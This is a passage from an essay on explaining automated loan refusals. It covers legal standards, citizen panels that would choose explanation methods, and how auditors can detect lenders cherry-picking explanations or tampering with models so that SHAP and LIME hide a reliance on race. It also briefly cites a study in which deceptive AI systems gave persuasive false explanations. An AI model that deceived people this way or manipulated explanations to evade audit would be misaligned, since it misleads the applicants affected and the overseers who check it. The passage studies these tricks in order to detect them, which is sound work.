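A government standard that specified the method would let people compare explanations. Under the present rules, two lenders can refuse the same person for the same reasons and send her letters explaining the decision by different methods. She can't tell whether the lenders judged her differently or only used different methods to explain their decisions. A researcher with thousands of these letters would have the same problem.

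A rule that named the method would also be easier to enforce. An official can rerun a named calculation to check whether the company reported the result correctly, but has to argue about whether information is "meaningful". CK waited more than five years after the federal court's ruling for the Court of Justice to explain what she was owed. A clearer rule might have shortened that wait, though some of the delay came from a city that declined to enforce a final judgment. A further 14 months came from the Court waiting for its own decision about Schufa. The law that named the method could also settle the doubt about using old customers' records by authorising their use.

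The elected European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted both the GDPR and the AI Act, so they clearly authorised the right to an explanation. But they didn't choose a method of explanation or specify who should, and by Lazar's test that omission does little to authorise the present arrangement, in which companies choose.

A method named in law could go out of date. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by specifying only the comparison group and requiring lenders to list every type of data they used, since neither requirement depends on the software.

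Box-ticking is a problem with or without a detailed standard. Bauer and colleagues expect companies to favour explanations that satisfy the law on paper but offer little insight, because good explanations are expensive. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about "equal weighting" is a fair example, and no detailed standard had encouraged it. A standard might make uninformative letters more uniform, but it would at least let an official prove that a required item was missing.

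### When the government is the provider

A public standard works best when the government has no stake in the explanation. When governments use automated systems to check benefit claims and guide police work, they have much the same reasons as a bank to avoid blame. They may also want to save money or look tough on fraud, and someone they refuse a benefit can't apply to another government.

Liberties cites the Dutch welfare scandal as a warning about automated decisions. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and used a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Candidate A would have been as awkward for that authority as for any lender. The Australian government also had an interest in keeping quiet about the income averaging behind its Robodebt demands.

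European law lets governments set some of the rules themselves. If a company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees the person at least human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. If a national law authorises the automated decision, that law sets the safeguards, and the GDPR requires only that they be suitable. Governments can restrict the right to an explanation by law, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Article 86 of the AI Act also allows exceptions in other laws, and a separate data protection directive covers most police work on crime.

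These powers have limits. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the EU overrode an Austrian law that put trade secrets first, and held that a member state can't decide in advance whether they outweigh a person's right to an explanation. A benefits office that wrote its own explanation rule would still answer to national courts, an independent data protection authority and ultimately the Court. That is more supervision than most banks' explanation methods get, but the supervision only works if the body that sets or reviews the rule is separate from the office that sends the letters.

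A bank's older system can stay outside the AI Act as long as its design doesn't change significantly, but older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Until then, someone refused a benefit by an older system may have to rely on the GDPR and whatever safeguards the government has written for itself.

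## Letting the people affected choose

A benefits office that writes the rule for explaining its own decisions has much the same conflict of interest as a bank. The people who receive the letters don't have this conflict, because they gain nothing when a letter hides a flaw in the model. They also know best what they need the explanation for.

Goethals and colleagues base their case for involving the people affected on the principle of affected interests. They cite a 2001 paper by the political scientist Archon Fung and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who studied places where ordinary residents had real power over public services. In the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, for example, residents met in assemblies to help decide how the city spent its investment budget. A borrower can judge what she needs from an explanation without knowing how to calculate a SHAP value, just as someone who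 lives on an unpaved street can judge how much a new road matters without knowing how to build one.

### Who counts as affected

To apply the principle, somebody must first decide whom a decision affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. For example, if loan refusal letters had to mention inputs that stand in for ethnicity, lenders might drop those inputs and approve people they now refuse. Those people may never learn that the decision affected them if the requirement is rejected.

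Goodin concluded that everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome should have a say. In practice, almost everyone would then have a say on almost everything, so nobody could recruit a panel on that basis. In 2013 Fung proposed a narrower version, roughly that people should be able to influence an organisation if it regularly or deeply affects their important interests.

Refused applicants clearly pass Fung's test. Accepted applicants have a smaller interest in refusal letters, though someone who got a loan at 19% might want to know what would have got her one at 8%. Future applicants have as much at stake as present ones, but nobody knows yet who they are. Shareholders and other borrowers bear the cost of bad loans, so they have a strong interest in whom the bank lends to. Their interest in how it explains refusals is much weaker, and comes mostly from the risk that applicants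 will use the explanations to game the model.

The principle also doesn't settle how much say each group should get. A bank might approve 700 of 1,000 applicants and refuse 300, 30 of them because of a proxy for ethnicity. If all 1,000 vote on whether letters must mention proxies, and most care more about a quick, simple letter, the 30 will be outvoted. Giving people votes in proportion to their stake might help, but someone would have to measure the stakes, and the bank would surely argue that its shareholders had the largest. It is simpler to reserve a good share of the seats for people whom lenders have refused, and to leave existing rights against discrimination out of the vote.

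### How much power each form of participation gives

Companies and governments describe very different activities as participation.

| Form | What a borrower does | Who makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Answers questions that someone else wrote | The organisation that reads the results |
| Consultation | Comments on a proposal | The organisation that made the proposal |
| Individual choice | Picks from the explanations the bank offers | The borrower, for her own letter only |
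| Binding panel | Helps to set a rule after hearing evidence | The panel, for every borrower the rule covers |

A survey gives people the least power, and its wording can affect the answers. Participants in one of the studies in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* used a slider to trade accuracy against explainability in five applications of AI. They read in the instructions that a more accurate AI is often less explainable. This claim is disputed, but participants who doubted it could not say so with the slider.

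Consultation lets people raise points that the organisers missed, but the organisers can go ahead regardless, as the CFPB did when it ended disparate-impact claims under Regulation B.

Individual choice gives a borrower control over the explanation in her own letter. When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, held discussions with industry in 2019, some participants suggested a hierarchy of explanations so that people could choose how much detail they wanted. A bank could also offer explanations for different purposes, such as one for people who want to reapply and another for people who want to know whether it treated them fairly.

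But the bank still decides which explanations people can choose from. If it offers the woman with the temporary job only candidates B and C, she will never see that gender appeared in candidate A. Even if it offers all five, she might pick the practical advice because she has no reason to suspect discrimination. Letting people choose therefore works much better for advice about reapplying than for evidence about the bank's conduct.

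A panel with binding powers could require every lender to offer that evidence as an option. The panel would need legal backing, because if lenders could reject its rules, it would be only advisory.

### How a panel could choose a method for loan refusals

There seems to be no case of a panel choosing the explanation method for real loan refusals. Existing research suggests how one might work:

1. The organisers draw members by lot from volunteers, with reserved seats for people whom lenders have refused.
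2. Witnesses explain how scoring models work, why accurate explanations conflict, and what the law already requires. Some argue for a particular method and others stay neutral.
3. The panel looks at a set of sample refusals, each with explanations from several methods.
4. Members agree on what the explanations are for, and which purposes come first when they clash.
5. Technical staff turn those priorities into a rule and run it on refusals the panel hasn't seen. The panel checks whether it likes the results and sends the rule back if it doesn't.
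6. The panel hands over a written specification that names the comparison group, the method, the rule for ranking candidates and a date for review.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, shows how the sample refusals might look. It presented a SHAP explanation, a table of counterfactuals from DiCE, and a rule from LORE, each with a short description of the method. Someone still has to draw up the list of options. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) matches types of method to types of user, and considers methods such as LIME best for developers and validators. It calls these matches starting points rather than recommendations, so a panel should be free to ask for methods that aren't on the list.

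For the woman with the temporary job, the panel would see that changing the fewest features produces candidate A, which mentions gender, and that choosing the shortest distance produces candidate C, which is easier to act on. Members don't need to understand the distance formula to see what information each rule includes or leaves out. They might decide that letters must first disclose when approval depended on a protected characteristic or a known proxy, and then give the most achievable change. Under that rule, she would receive both A and C.

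*EARN Fairness* (2024) describes a similar process for fairness metrics, which are formulas for measuring whether a model treats groups equally. People with no background in AI hear an explanation of the metrics, state their preferences, review them and negotiate a choice. The paper warns against the popular shortcut of letting people choose between models and inferring which metric they prefer. This is less demanding, but people don't see the metrics, so the result may not match what they think is fair. A panel that only picked its favourite letters would have the same problem, because two rules can produce the same letter for one applicant and very different letters for another.

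The panel also needs a voting rule, and different rules can produce different winners. In an invented example, 18 members rank three kinds of letter. "Reasons" lists the inputs that most affected the decision, "changes" describes what would have led to a different outcome, and "data" lists everything the bank knew about the applicant.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
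| 7 | Changes | Data | Reasons |
| 6 | Reasons | Data | Changes |
| 5 | Data | Reasons | Changes |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the panel picks changes, with 7 votes. If the option with the fewest first choices is eliminated and the other two go to a run-off, the 5 members who wanted data switch to reasons, which beats changes by 11 to 7. If the winner is the option that beats each of the others in a direct contest, the panel picks data, which beats changes by 11 to 7 and reasons by 12 to 6. An organiser who saw these rankings before announcing the voting rule could therefore make any of the three win, just as a bank can pick an explanation by choosing its distance measure afterwards.

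*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies the mathematical theory of voting to the control of AI. It treats an AI system as a function that turns people's preferences into outcomes, and tests it against conditions such as Pareto efficiency, which rules out an outcome if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. The paper acknowledges that researchers don't yet have good ways to find out what non-experts want when a decision is technically complex, and choosing an explanation method is such a decision.

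### Two citizens' juries on explanations

The best-known attempt to involve the public in rules about explanations was a pair of citizens' juries held in England in February 2019. In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear evidence on a policy question for several days and then reach conclusions. The government had asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. To inform it, the ICO and a patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) describes them, and *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) analyses them in more detail.

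The two juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each had 18 members and met for five days. The organisers chose the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and also tried to match the public's views on automation. For the first two days the jurors heard from four expert witnesses, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanations. They then considered four scenarios. In each, an organisation could choose a system that was 75% accurate and fully explained its decisions, one that was 85% accurate and partly explained them, or one that was 95% accurate and explained nothing.

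| Scenario | Full explanation, 75% accurate | Partial explanation, 85% accurate | No explanation, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors overwhelmingly preferred accuracy to explanations in medicine, but most wanted at least a partial explanation in recruitment and criminal justice. They reasoned sensibly that a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to improve or to challenge bias, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you've won. That comparison works for people who get the kidney or the loan, but a refused borrower wants to check how the decision was made.

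None of the scenarios involved credit. A loan refusal is probably closest to the recruitment case, because the applicant may be able to change something and the data may reflect past discrimination. However, the juries had to weigh explanations against a 20-point loss of accuracy, which made explanations much harder to favour. The ICO acknowledges that some experts consider this a false choice. It also reports that some people from industry wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so easily if they had imagined receiving the wrong diagnosis themselves.

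The jurors' votes are evidence of the situations in which people want an explanation, and of why they want one. The ICO states that it didn't ask jurors about the format, content or timing of explanations, so the results don't show whether the public would prefer attributions or counterfactuals.

The Manchester and Coventry juries show how much a panel's decision can depend on who is on it. Both heard the same witnesses and used the same materials. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the partial explanation. A single binding panel could have reached either result, so a regulator would do well to run several and investigate if they disagree.

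### Studies of an Austrian employment algorithm

Austria's public employment agency planned to use an algorithm to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. The algorithm based its predictions on age, gender, citizenship, education and other characteristics, and counted caring duties only for women. The agency would give regular support to people with medium chances, give less to those with high chances, and send those with low chances to another facility. The system never went into regular use, but it gave researchers a realistic case to explain.

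In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained an algorithm to 30 people using the example of a fictional job-seeker. Each participant received the same information, either as a text, in a conversation or through an interactive display. The researchers assigned the formats, so the study tested how well participants understood the algorithm, not which format they would have chosen. Participants were able to discuss the algorithm's fairness afterwards, but the quality of their arguments varied with how well they had understood it.

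A second study came closer to testing choice. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) gave 43 people a collection of 36 short explanations, arranged as questions and answers about the algorithm's data, workings, use and context. Participants picked the ones they wanted, solved four tasks and decided whether the agency should use the algorithm. Twelve people worked alone and the other 31 worked in eight groups, including two groups of people whom such a system would assess.

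Groups built a shared understanding and found arguments for and against the algorithm. People working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but missed having others to talk to. A panel might therefore do best if its members study the sample refusals alone before they discuss them. The participants chose explanations only for themselves, from a collection the researchers had written, and didn't choose a method that a provider would have to use for other people.

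### Accepting a rule one voted against

Any panel will disappoint some of the people it represents. Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them "losers' consent". Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI and Collective Decisions* with 181 people in the United States, who voted on three workplace proposals, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before voting, about half gave a long spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. A separately chosen half, which could include some of the same people, saw a display of other people's predicted positions and could listen to them describe their experiences. The researchers told all participants that the decision had gone against their vote.

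Among people who hadn't given an interview, those who saw the display trusted the process more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood the decision better (by 0.77). The effect on their willingness to comply was smaller and less certain. Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview may have made people feel more invested, so they minded more when they lost.

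The study didn't test the choice of explanations, and five days on a panel is very different from an online session. But its results suggest that people refused loans might accept a panel's rule more readily if they could hear why its members chose it. A panel could publish short recordings in which members describe being refused themselves and explain their votes.

The experiment also shows how easily an organiser could abuse that effect. One participant suspected that the vote percentages weren't real, but was reassured by hearing their own recorded voice in the display. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers had chosen which people to show so that the average opinion matched the result they had planned. Accurate but selected evidence led participants to trust a rigged decision, and critics fear that a bank's explanations will do the same.

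### People may prefer what persuades them

The most serious objection to a panel is that its members may choose the explanations that convince them, even when other explanations would serve them better.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how easily an explanation can win people over. They recruited 47 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions and asked which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant is risky to release. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted.

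The researchers also built three explanations of the model, each a set of simple rules that gave the same answer as the model for at least 97% of defendants. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two facts they wanted | 10% |
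| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with the two facts they wanted, but not race or gender | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The trick works because other facts can stand in for race. If everyone in one district belonged to one ethnic group and everyone elsewhere to another, an explanation that used only district would correctly predict every decision of a model that used only ethnicity, but it would give the wrong reason for them.

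Language models can make bad explanations more persuasive. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*) tested this with 1,192 people. An AI system that deceived people about whether information was true was more persuasive when it explained its answer, and its deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did. Those explanations were false, so the result doesn't directly apply to a choice among accurate ones. But a panel comparing letters written by a language model could easily choose the most fluent one.

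The closest evidence on lending comes from *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the University of Warwick. The researchers showed 8,860 British adults five imaginary credit decisions, three of which were wrong, and asked them to accept or challenge each one. Each person was randomly given one of four types of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. Another showed which inputs the algorithm used and how much they mattered. A third combined parts of both, and the fullest added the exact rule behind the decision.

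| Explanation | Decisions judged correctly | Found the information sufficient | Felt confident about challenging errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of data | 82% | 62% | 72% |
| Important inputs | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Combination | 78% | 75% | 76% |
| Combination and exact rule | 75% | 78% | 76% |

People were most satisfied with the explanation that helped them least. The difference between explanations was much larger for some mistakes. In one case, the algorithm ignored an applicant's income of £280,000 and rejected the application. The decision was challenged by 51% of people who saw only the list of data, compared with 31% of those who also saw the exact rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and forgot to ask whether the rule made sense.

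The fuller explanations did help people identify the most important input, and two of them made people slightly better at noticing that the algorithm had used incorrect data. The applicants were also imaginary, and participants might examine a refusal of their own more carefully. Still, a panel that voted for whichever letter felt most complete would probably have chosen the one with the exact rule. Schmude and colleagues mention a similar result from earlier research, in which lay people preferred visual explanations but performed better with written ones.

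### Helping a panel resist persuasion

Companies and officials can make the same mistake. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed sometimes chose the explanation that matched their intuition, and Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students had more relevant training than most people on a panel would. So someone else wouldn't necessarily choose better than a panel, but the panel needs more than attractive sample letters to choose from.

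Seeing several explanations of the same model seems to help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students question the bail model with a tool that could, for example, show how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but this result is close to the 9.1% among students who saw the model itself. It also supports showing the panel the explanations that each candidate rule would reject.

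Expert witnesses can point out what a letter omits, as long as the lenders don't choose all of them. The organisers of the English juries had three people with no stake in the result check all the materials for bias. A loan panel could go further and hear from a witness whose only task is to find the most damaging fact that each proposed rule would hide.

The evidence that discussion itself protects people is weaker. Members of a group can correct one another's mistakes, but they can also value harmony over argument, and the people in the Austrian study did better on the tasks when they worked alone. One Coventry juror felt "like quite an expert" by the end, according to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that helped run the juries. However, in Belton and colleagues' experiment, the people who felt more confident made worse judgements.

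A better solution is for the panel to choose criteria and leave the methods to technical staff. Ordinary borrowers would struggle to judge how many altered records LIME should generate, but they are well placed to decide that a letter should reveal possible discrimination before it offers advice, or that it should never recommend a change without mentioning the resulting interest rate. Researchers could then plant faults in models and test which method meets the criteria. If borrowers said that they most wanted to be able to spot mistakes, Belton and colleagues' experiment suggests that the list of data would serve them better than the explanations people found more satisfying.

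This gives some power back to the technical staff, because they would have to define a criterion such as "reveal possible discrimination" and could choose a definition that misses most proxies. The panel would therefore have to see the results on new cases and be able to reject them, and the staff would have to answer to the panel rather than to the lenders.

### Token participation

An organisation can also set up a panel mainly to make its plans look democratic. In 1969 the American policy adviser Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder with eight rungs. She classed informing people, consulting them and giving them a few seats on a committee as tokenism, because the people in charge could still do as they liked. A bank that invited six customers to comment on three letters it had already approved would clearly fit her definition.

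The English juries had more substance than that, but their conclusions weren't binding. According to HERC, a health research centre in Manchester, jurors met policymakers at a workshop in May 2019, and the results fed into the ICO's guidance. The ICO also consulted industry at three round-table discussions, where 43 of the 57 participants came from the private sector. The participants generally agreed that the guidance shouldn't be too prescriptive. One worried that educating the public might lead more people to use their rights, which some organisations might not want. The ICO acknowledged the imbalance and warned that its findings might overstate private companies' concerns.

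Feeling heard is a poor test of whether participation is real. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, people interviewed by the AI felt more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, though nothing they said could change the result. A company could likewise use cheap AI interviews to make thousands of customers feel involved in a decision it had already made.

To make the process more trustworthy, participants in the experiment wanted to see the vote count and the reasons a proposal had failed, and some wanted to be able to revise proposals instead of just voting yes or no. Arnstein thought that partnerships worked best when citizens had an organised group behind them, payment for their time, and enough funds to hire and fire their own technical and legal advisers. Having its own advisers matters a great deal for a loan panel, since members who depend on a lender's analysts can only choose from what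 those analysts show them.

### Cost and unequal voice

Panels are expensive. The English jurors each received £500 for their five days and £25 for expenses, or £18,900 for 36 people, before paying for organisers, witnesses or rooms. Fulay and colleagues note that larger citizens' assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and often seat only 100 to 200 people.

Whether that is too much depends on how many borrowers the rule covers. A $500,000 panel would cost a small lender with 20,000 applications a year $25 per application. It would cost less than a cent each if spread over the 75.5 million credit card applications that Greene and colleagues estimate Americans make each year. This is a strong practical argument for one national panel over a separate panel at each bank. It would also be harder for any single lender to influence a national panel.

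Even a well-paid panel can leave out the people who most need a voice. The English organisers found 89% of their jurors through a job website, so people who rarely go online had little chance of taking part. Someone with two jobs or small children may be unable to give up five days, whatever the pay. The juries also represented the general public rather than the people whom automated decisions harm. A panel that matched the whole population might include hardly anyone who had recently been refused a loan.

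The choice of witnesses can create a similar imbalance. In the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke survivors. In the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios, they heard from recruitment staff and justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from anyone who would be subject to the systems' decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the votes. A loan panel could avoid this imbalance by hearing from refused borrowers, including some who learned only later that their refusal letter had left out the main reason.

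## Whether outsiders can check the choice

A panel of borrowers might order every lender to tell people when a refusal depended on their gender. The lenders would still hold the models, run the explanation software and write the letters, so the order would achieve little unless outsiders could check whether lenders obeyed it. The same is true of a regulator's rule or a lender's own promise.

### What an auditor can detect

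Hinns and colleagues tested this with census data, a model that predicts people's income, and an imaginary provider that wanted to keep sex, marital status and family relationship out of its explanations. The provider used a version of DiCE that changes features at random until the prediction flips. These changes depend on a seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, so the same seed always produces the same explanation. The provider ran ten seeds for each person and chose among the resulting explanations.

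An auditor with full access gets the provider's code, model, seeds and stated rule, and can regenerate all ten candidate explanations to check which one the rule selects. When the provider claimed to choose the closest candidate, checking ten people was enough to expose it, because some of its explanations were further away than other candidates. When it claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in ten cases. Many candidates tie on the number of changes, and each time the provider had a harmless explanation among those tied for the fewest. Among the first 100 people, the auditor could find a candidate with fewer changes for eight.

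A fairly small audit would probably expose the provider. If 8% of cases reveal what it did, an auditor who checks 10 at random has a 43% chance of missing all of them, but one who checks 36 has only a 5% chance. A fixed tie-break, such as always using the lowest-numbered seed, would probably have exposed the provider sooner, because the provider could no longer have picked the harmless candidate from a tie. However, the result comes from one dataset, and few auditors will get this much access.

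Detection is much harder if the provider discloses its method but not its random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could change any feature with runs that couldn't change the sensitive ones, using 100 pairs with matching seeds and the same 500 people. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, despite having fewer options. This version of DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, so barring some features can steer it away from unnecessary changes. An auditor who knew only that the explanations were short could not tell whether the provider had barred the sensitive features or the seed had happened to produce short explanations.

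The auditor could also count how often sex appears in the explanations. If it appears in unrestricted runs for 60 of 500 people but never in the bank's letters, the bank has almost certainly excluded it. The auditor still wouldn't know why, because an honest bank might also exclude sex to avoid giving useless advice.

Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible in practice if the auditor has only the letters. Almost any explanation could rank first under some model, method and rule, and the auditor doesn't know which ones the bank used. The main exception is a bank that claims to use a simple model. Suppose its letters together imply that the model approves men only if they earn €50,000 or less, and women only if they earn more. No model that just adds up weighted inputs can do this, so the bank must have misdescribed something.

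Refused applicants might try to make up for their lack of access by pooling their letters. A LIME explanation describes how the model treats people similar to the applicant, so a group could compare it with the decisions those people received. But similar people are hard to find. If two people count as similar only when they fall in the same half of the population on each of 20 unrelated features, about one person in a million would be similar to a given applicant. A charity with 10,000 letters would usually have none from anyone similar.

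Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that an audit of this kind needs more cases when each explanation covers fewer people. They conclude that groups of users, even with a charity's help, cannot audit explanations of complex models with many inputs. Their proof covers methods like LIME but not SHAP. People who pool their letters can still check whether a bank gives women less useful advice than men, because they only need to compare the letters with each other.

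### Why reproducing an explanation isn't enough

If an auditor runs the bank's code with the bank's seed and gets the same explanation, the auditor knows that the code can produce it but not how many other seeds the bank tried. Suppose nine in ten seeds produce an explanation that mentions gender. A bank that tries 30 seeds has a 96% chance of finding at least one that doesn't, and that seed will reproduce the same explanation every time. The bank could also try many methods or settings and disclose only the ones it liked.

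An auditor can prove that a bank cherry-picked its explanation by finding one candidate that the bank's real rule ranks higher, but to rule out cherry-picking, the auditor would have to examine every candidate the bank considered, including any it never disclosed.

### Models built to look harmless

A bank can also tamper with the model itself, so that it treats the artificial records used by LIME and SHAP differently from real applications. The model might score real applicants by race and artificial ones by some innocuous feature, so that the explanation shows that feature instead of race.

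*Rule of Thumb* (2026) tested SHAP and a new method, also called Rule of Thumb, on a model manipulated in this way. The table gives the share of explanations that ranked each input first.

| Top-ranked input | SHAP | Rule of Thumb |
|---|---|---|
| The decoy | 87% | 0% |
| Race | 4% | 90.5% |
| Anything else | 9% | 9.5% |

SHAP still ranked race among the top three inputs in about half of its explanations, so this trick works best if the bank gives only one reason. The bank could try to push race further down the list by adding more decoys.

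*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes AXE, a test of whether an explanation is right. If an explanation names gender as the most important input, AXE finds the real people most similar to the applicant on gender alone and uses the model's decisions about them to predict its decision about the applicant. The explanation scores well if such predictions are usually right. AXE uses only real records, so the model's behaviour on artificial ones can't distort the result.

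Rawal and colleagues built models that based decisions on race or gender and were designed to mislead the explanation tools LIME or SHAP. In all ten comparisons, a test called AXE scored the correct explanation higher than explanations that named a decoy input. Two older tests, which alter an input and measure how much the output changes, were wrong half the time. Gender alone predicted every decision of one German Credit model, while the decoy predicted 68% of them.

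These models were unusually easy to catch because each relied on a single forbidden feature. AXE scores inputs by how well they predict the model's decisions, so it would give postcode and race the same score if postcode matched race perfectly. It also can't detect cherry-picking among accurate explanations, such as a bank's choice of candidate C over candidate A.

Popoola and Sheppard are more pessimistic about such tests. They argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly, because records of its inputs and outputs can't show this without assumptions about what causes what. A test like AXE could still catch a bank that used a known trick, but a pass would not prove that the bank's model was fair.

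### Publishing the method and fixing it in advance

The easiest remedy is to make banks publish how they produce explanations. Hinns and colleagues want banks to disclose every setting and seed, and how long the software searches, preferably in steps rather than minutes because a faster computer checks more candidates per minute. With these details and access to the model, an auditor could rerun the method and catch a bank that departed from its stated rule. But the bank could still leave out the methods and seeds it had tried and rejected.

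If the bank fixed its method before any application arrived, it could not choose a rule to suit a particular case. It could deposit a dated copy of the specification with the regulator, including the random seeds it will use and their order. Hinns and colleagues also suggest combining results from several seeds, so that the applicant's explanation doesn't depend on a single run.

But before committing to a specification, a bank could test 20 of them on last year's refusals, count how often gender appears in the explanations each one produces, and deposit the one where it appears least. The bank would then follow its published rule perfectly, and it could repeat the selection each time it retrained its model.

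A common specification for all lenders would remove most of this freedom, and Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators agree on one for each field, such as banking. Someone would still have to choose it, and a poor choice would affect every borrower. But auditors could at least check each bank against a rule it hadn't written.

### Giving several explanations

A bank that has to send five explanations instead of one will find it harder to leave out the revealing one. The rule would have to require the explanations to differ substantially, or the bank could send the same advice five times with target incomes from €30,000 to €34,000. A better rule might require one explanation from a search that could change any feature, including gender, and another from a search limited to things the applicant could act on.

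Even several explanations are only a small sample of what a complex model does. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine what an explanation lets its recipient safely conclude about how the model treats other people. They consider every model that the bank might be using and that would give the applicant the same decision. They call an explanation uninformative if it rules out no pattern of decisions about other people.

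SHAP explanations and ordinary counterfactuals are provably uninformative by this standard if the model could be arbitrarily complex, even when the provider is honest. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of €45,000, but a complex model could approve her at exactly that income and refuse her at €45,500. Pooling many people's explanations does not solve this problem.

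This standard is demanding because it counts only what people can conclude with certainty. If a hundred letters all gave postcode as the main reason, most people would reasonably suspect that the model relied on postcode. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future research.

They also find an exception that a regulator could use. A counterfactual is informative if the bank can guarantee that it is the closest, because the applicant then knows that the model would refuse every application closer to hers. Most software can't guarantee this, since it stops searching when it finds something good enough. A rule requiring the closest counterfactual would therefore also have to require a more thorough search, which may be practical only for fairly simple models.

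### Independent auditors and who pays them

An auditor can check much more than an applicant can, if the law gives it enough access. The auditor should choose which cases to examine, because a bank would pick ones that reflect well on it. The auditor should also be able to read the bank's computer logs and question staff. That is the most direct way to find explanations the bank generated and threw away, if the law makes the bank keep them on record.

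Bordt and colleagues warn that outside checks take a lot of staff and money. Even with all the code and data, outsiders may be unable to reconstruct a system that a large team spent years building. They also note that an auditor can hardly object when a company chooses one sensible model or setting over another, though the choice can change every explanation. Without a public standard to apply, an auditor checking a bank would have to accept whatever reasonable method the bank preferred.

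Independence also depends on who pays. If a bank hires its auditor and can replace it next year, the auditor has good reason to be lenient. Bond issuers pay the credit-rating agencies, which gave top grades to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks could instead pay a levy to the regulator, which would choose and pay each bank's auditor. A government that wanted less enforcement could still underfund the scheme or appoint friendly auditors, so the auditors' reports should be public.

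### Models simple enough to read

The remedies described above try to monitor a choice that the bank makes, but a readable model removes much of that choice. A decision tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight results, and an applicant could read all eight on one page. If the bank told her only about her income, she could check whether the tree also used her job. A tree with 20 levels could have more than a million results, so a bank should get credit for using a decision tree only if the tree is small.

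Simple models also make post-hoc explanations more useful. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations and ordinary counterfactuals become informative for trees of limited depth, because such a tree can't have a separate rule for every applicant. The recipient has to know about the limit, so the bank would have to disclose it and someone would have to confirm it.

A readable model can still be unfair. If a short decision tree used rental history as a proxy for race, auditors would need to compare its decisions across groups to find out. The bank also chooses which inputs the model can use. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but they had no research to confirm it.

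### Proving that the bank followed its method

Some lenders will want to keep their models secret, which makes it hard for an applicant to check anything. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, offer a way round this using a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of cryptography that lets one party prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data behind it. Their system uses LIME and works as follows:

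1. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short string of characters calculated from the model's internal numbers. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the bank can't swap in a different model that matches it. The bank also fixes its LIME settings, and commits to a secret random number.
2. The applicant submits her application with a random number of her own. The bank combines the two numbers to generate the artificial records that LIME needs, so neither side can choose records that suit it.
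3. The bank sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof covers the generation of the records, the model's score for each one, and the simple model that LIME fitted to those scores.
4. Her software checks the proof against the published commitment. If the bank used another model, changed a setting or tried a different seed, the check fails.

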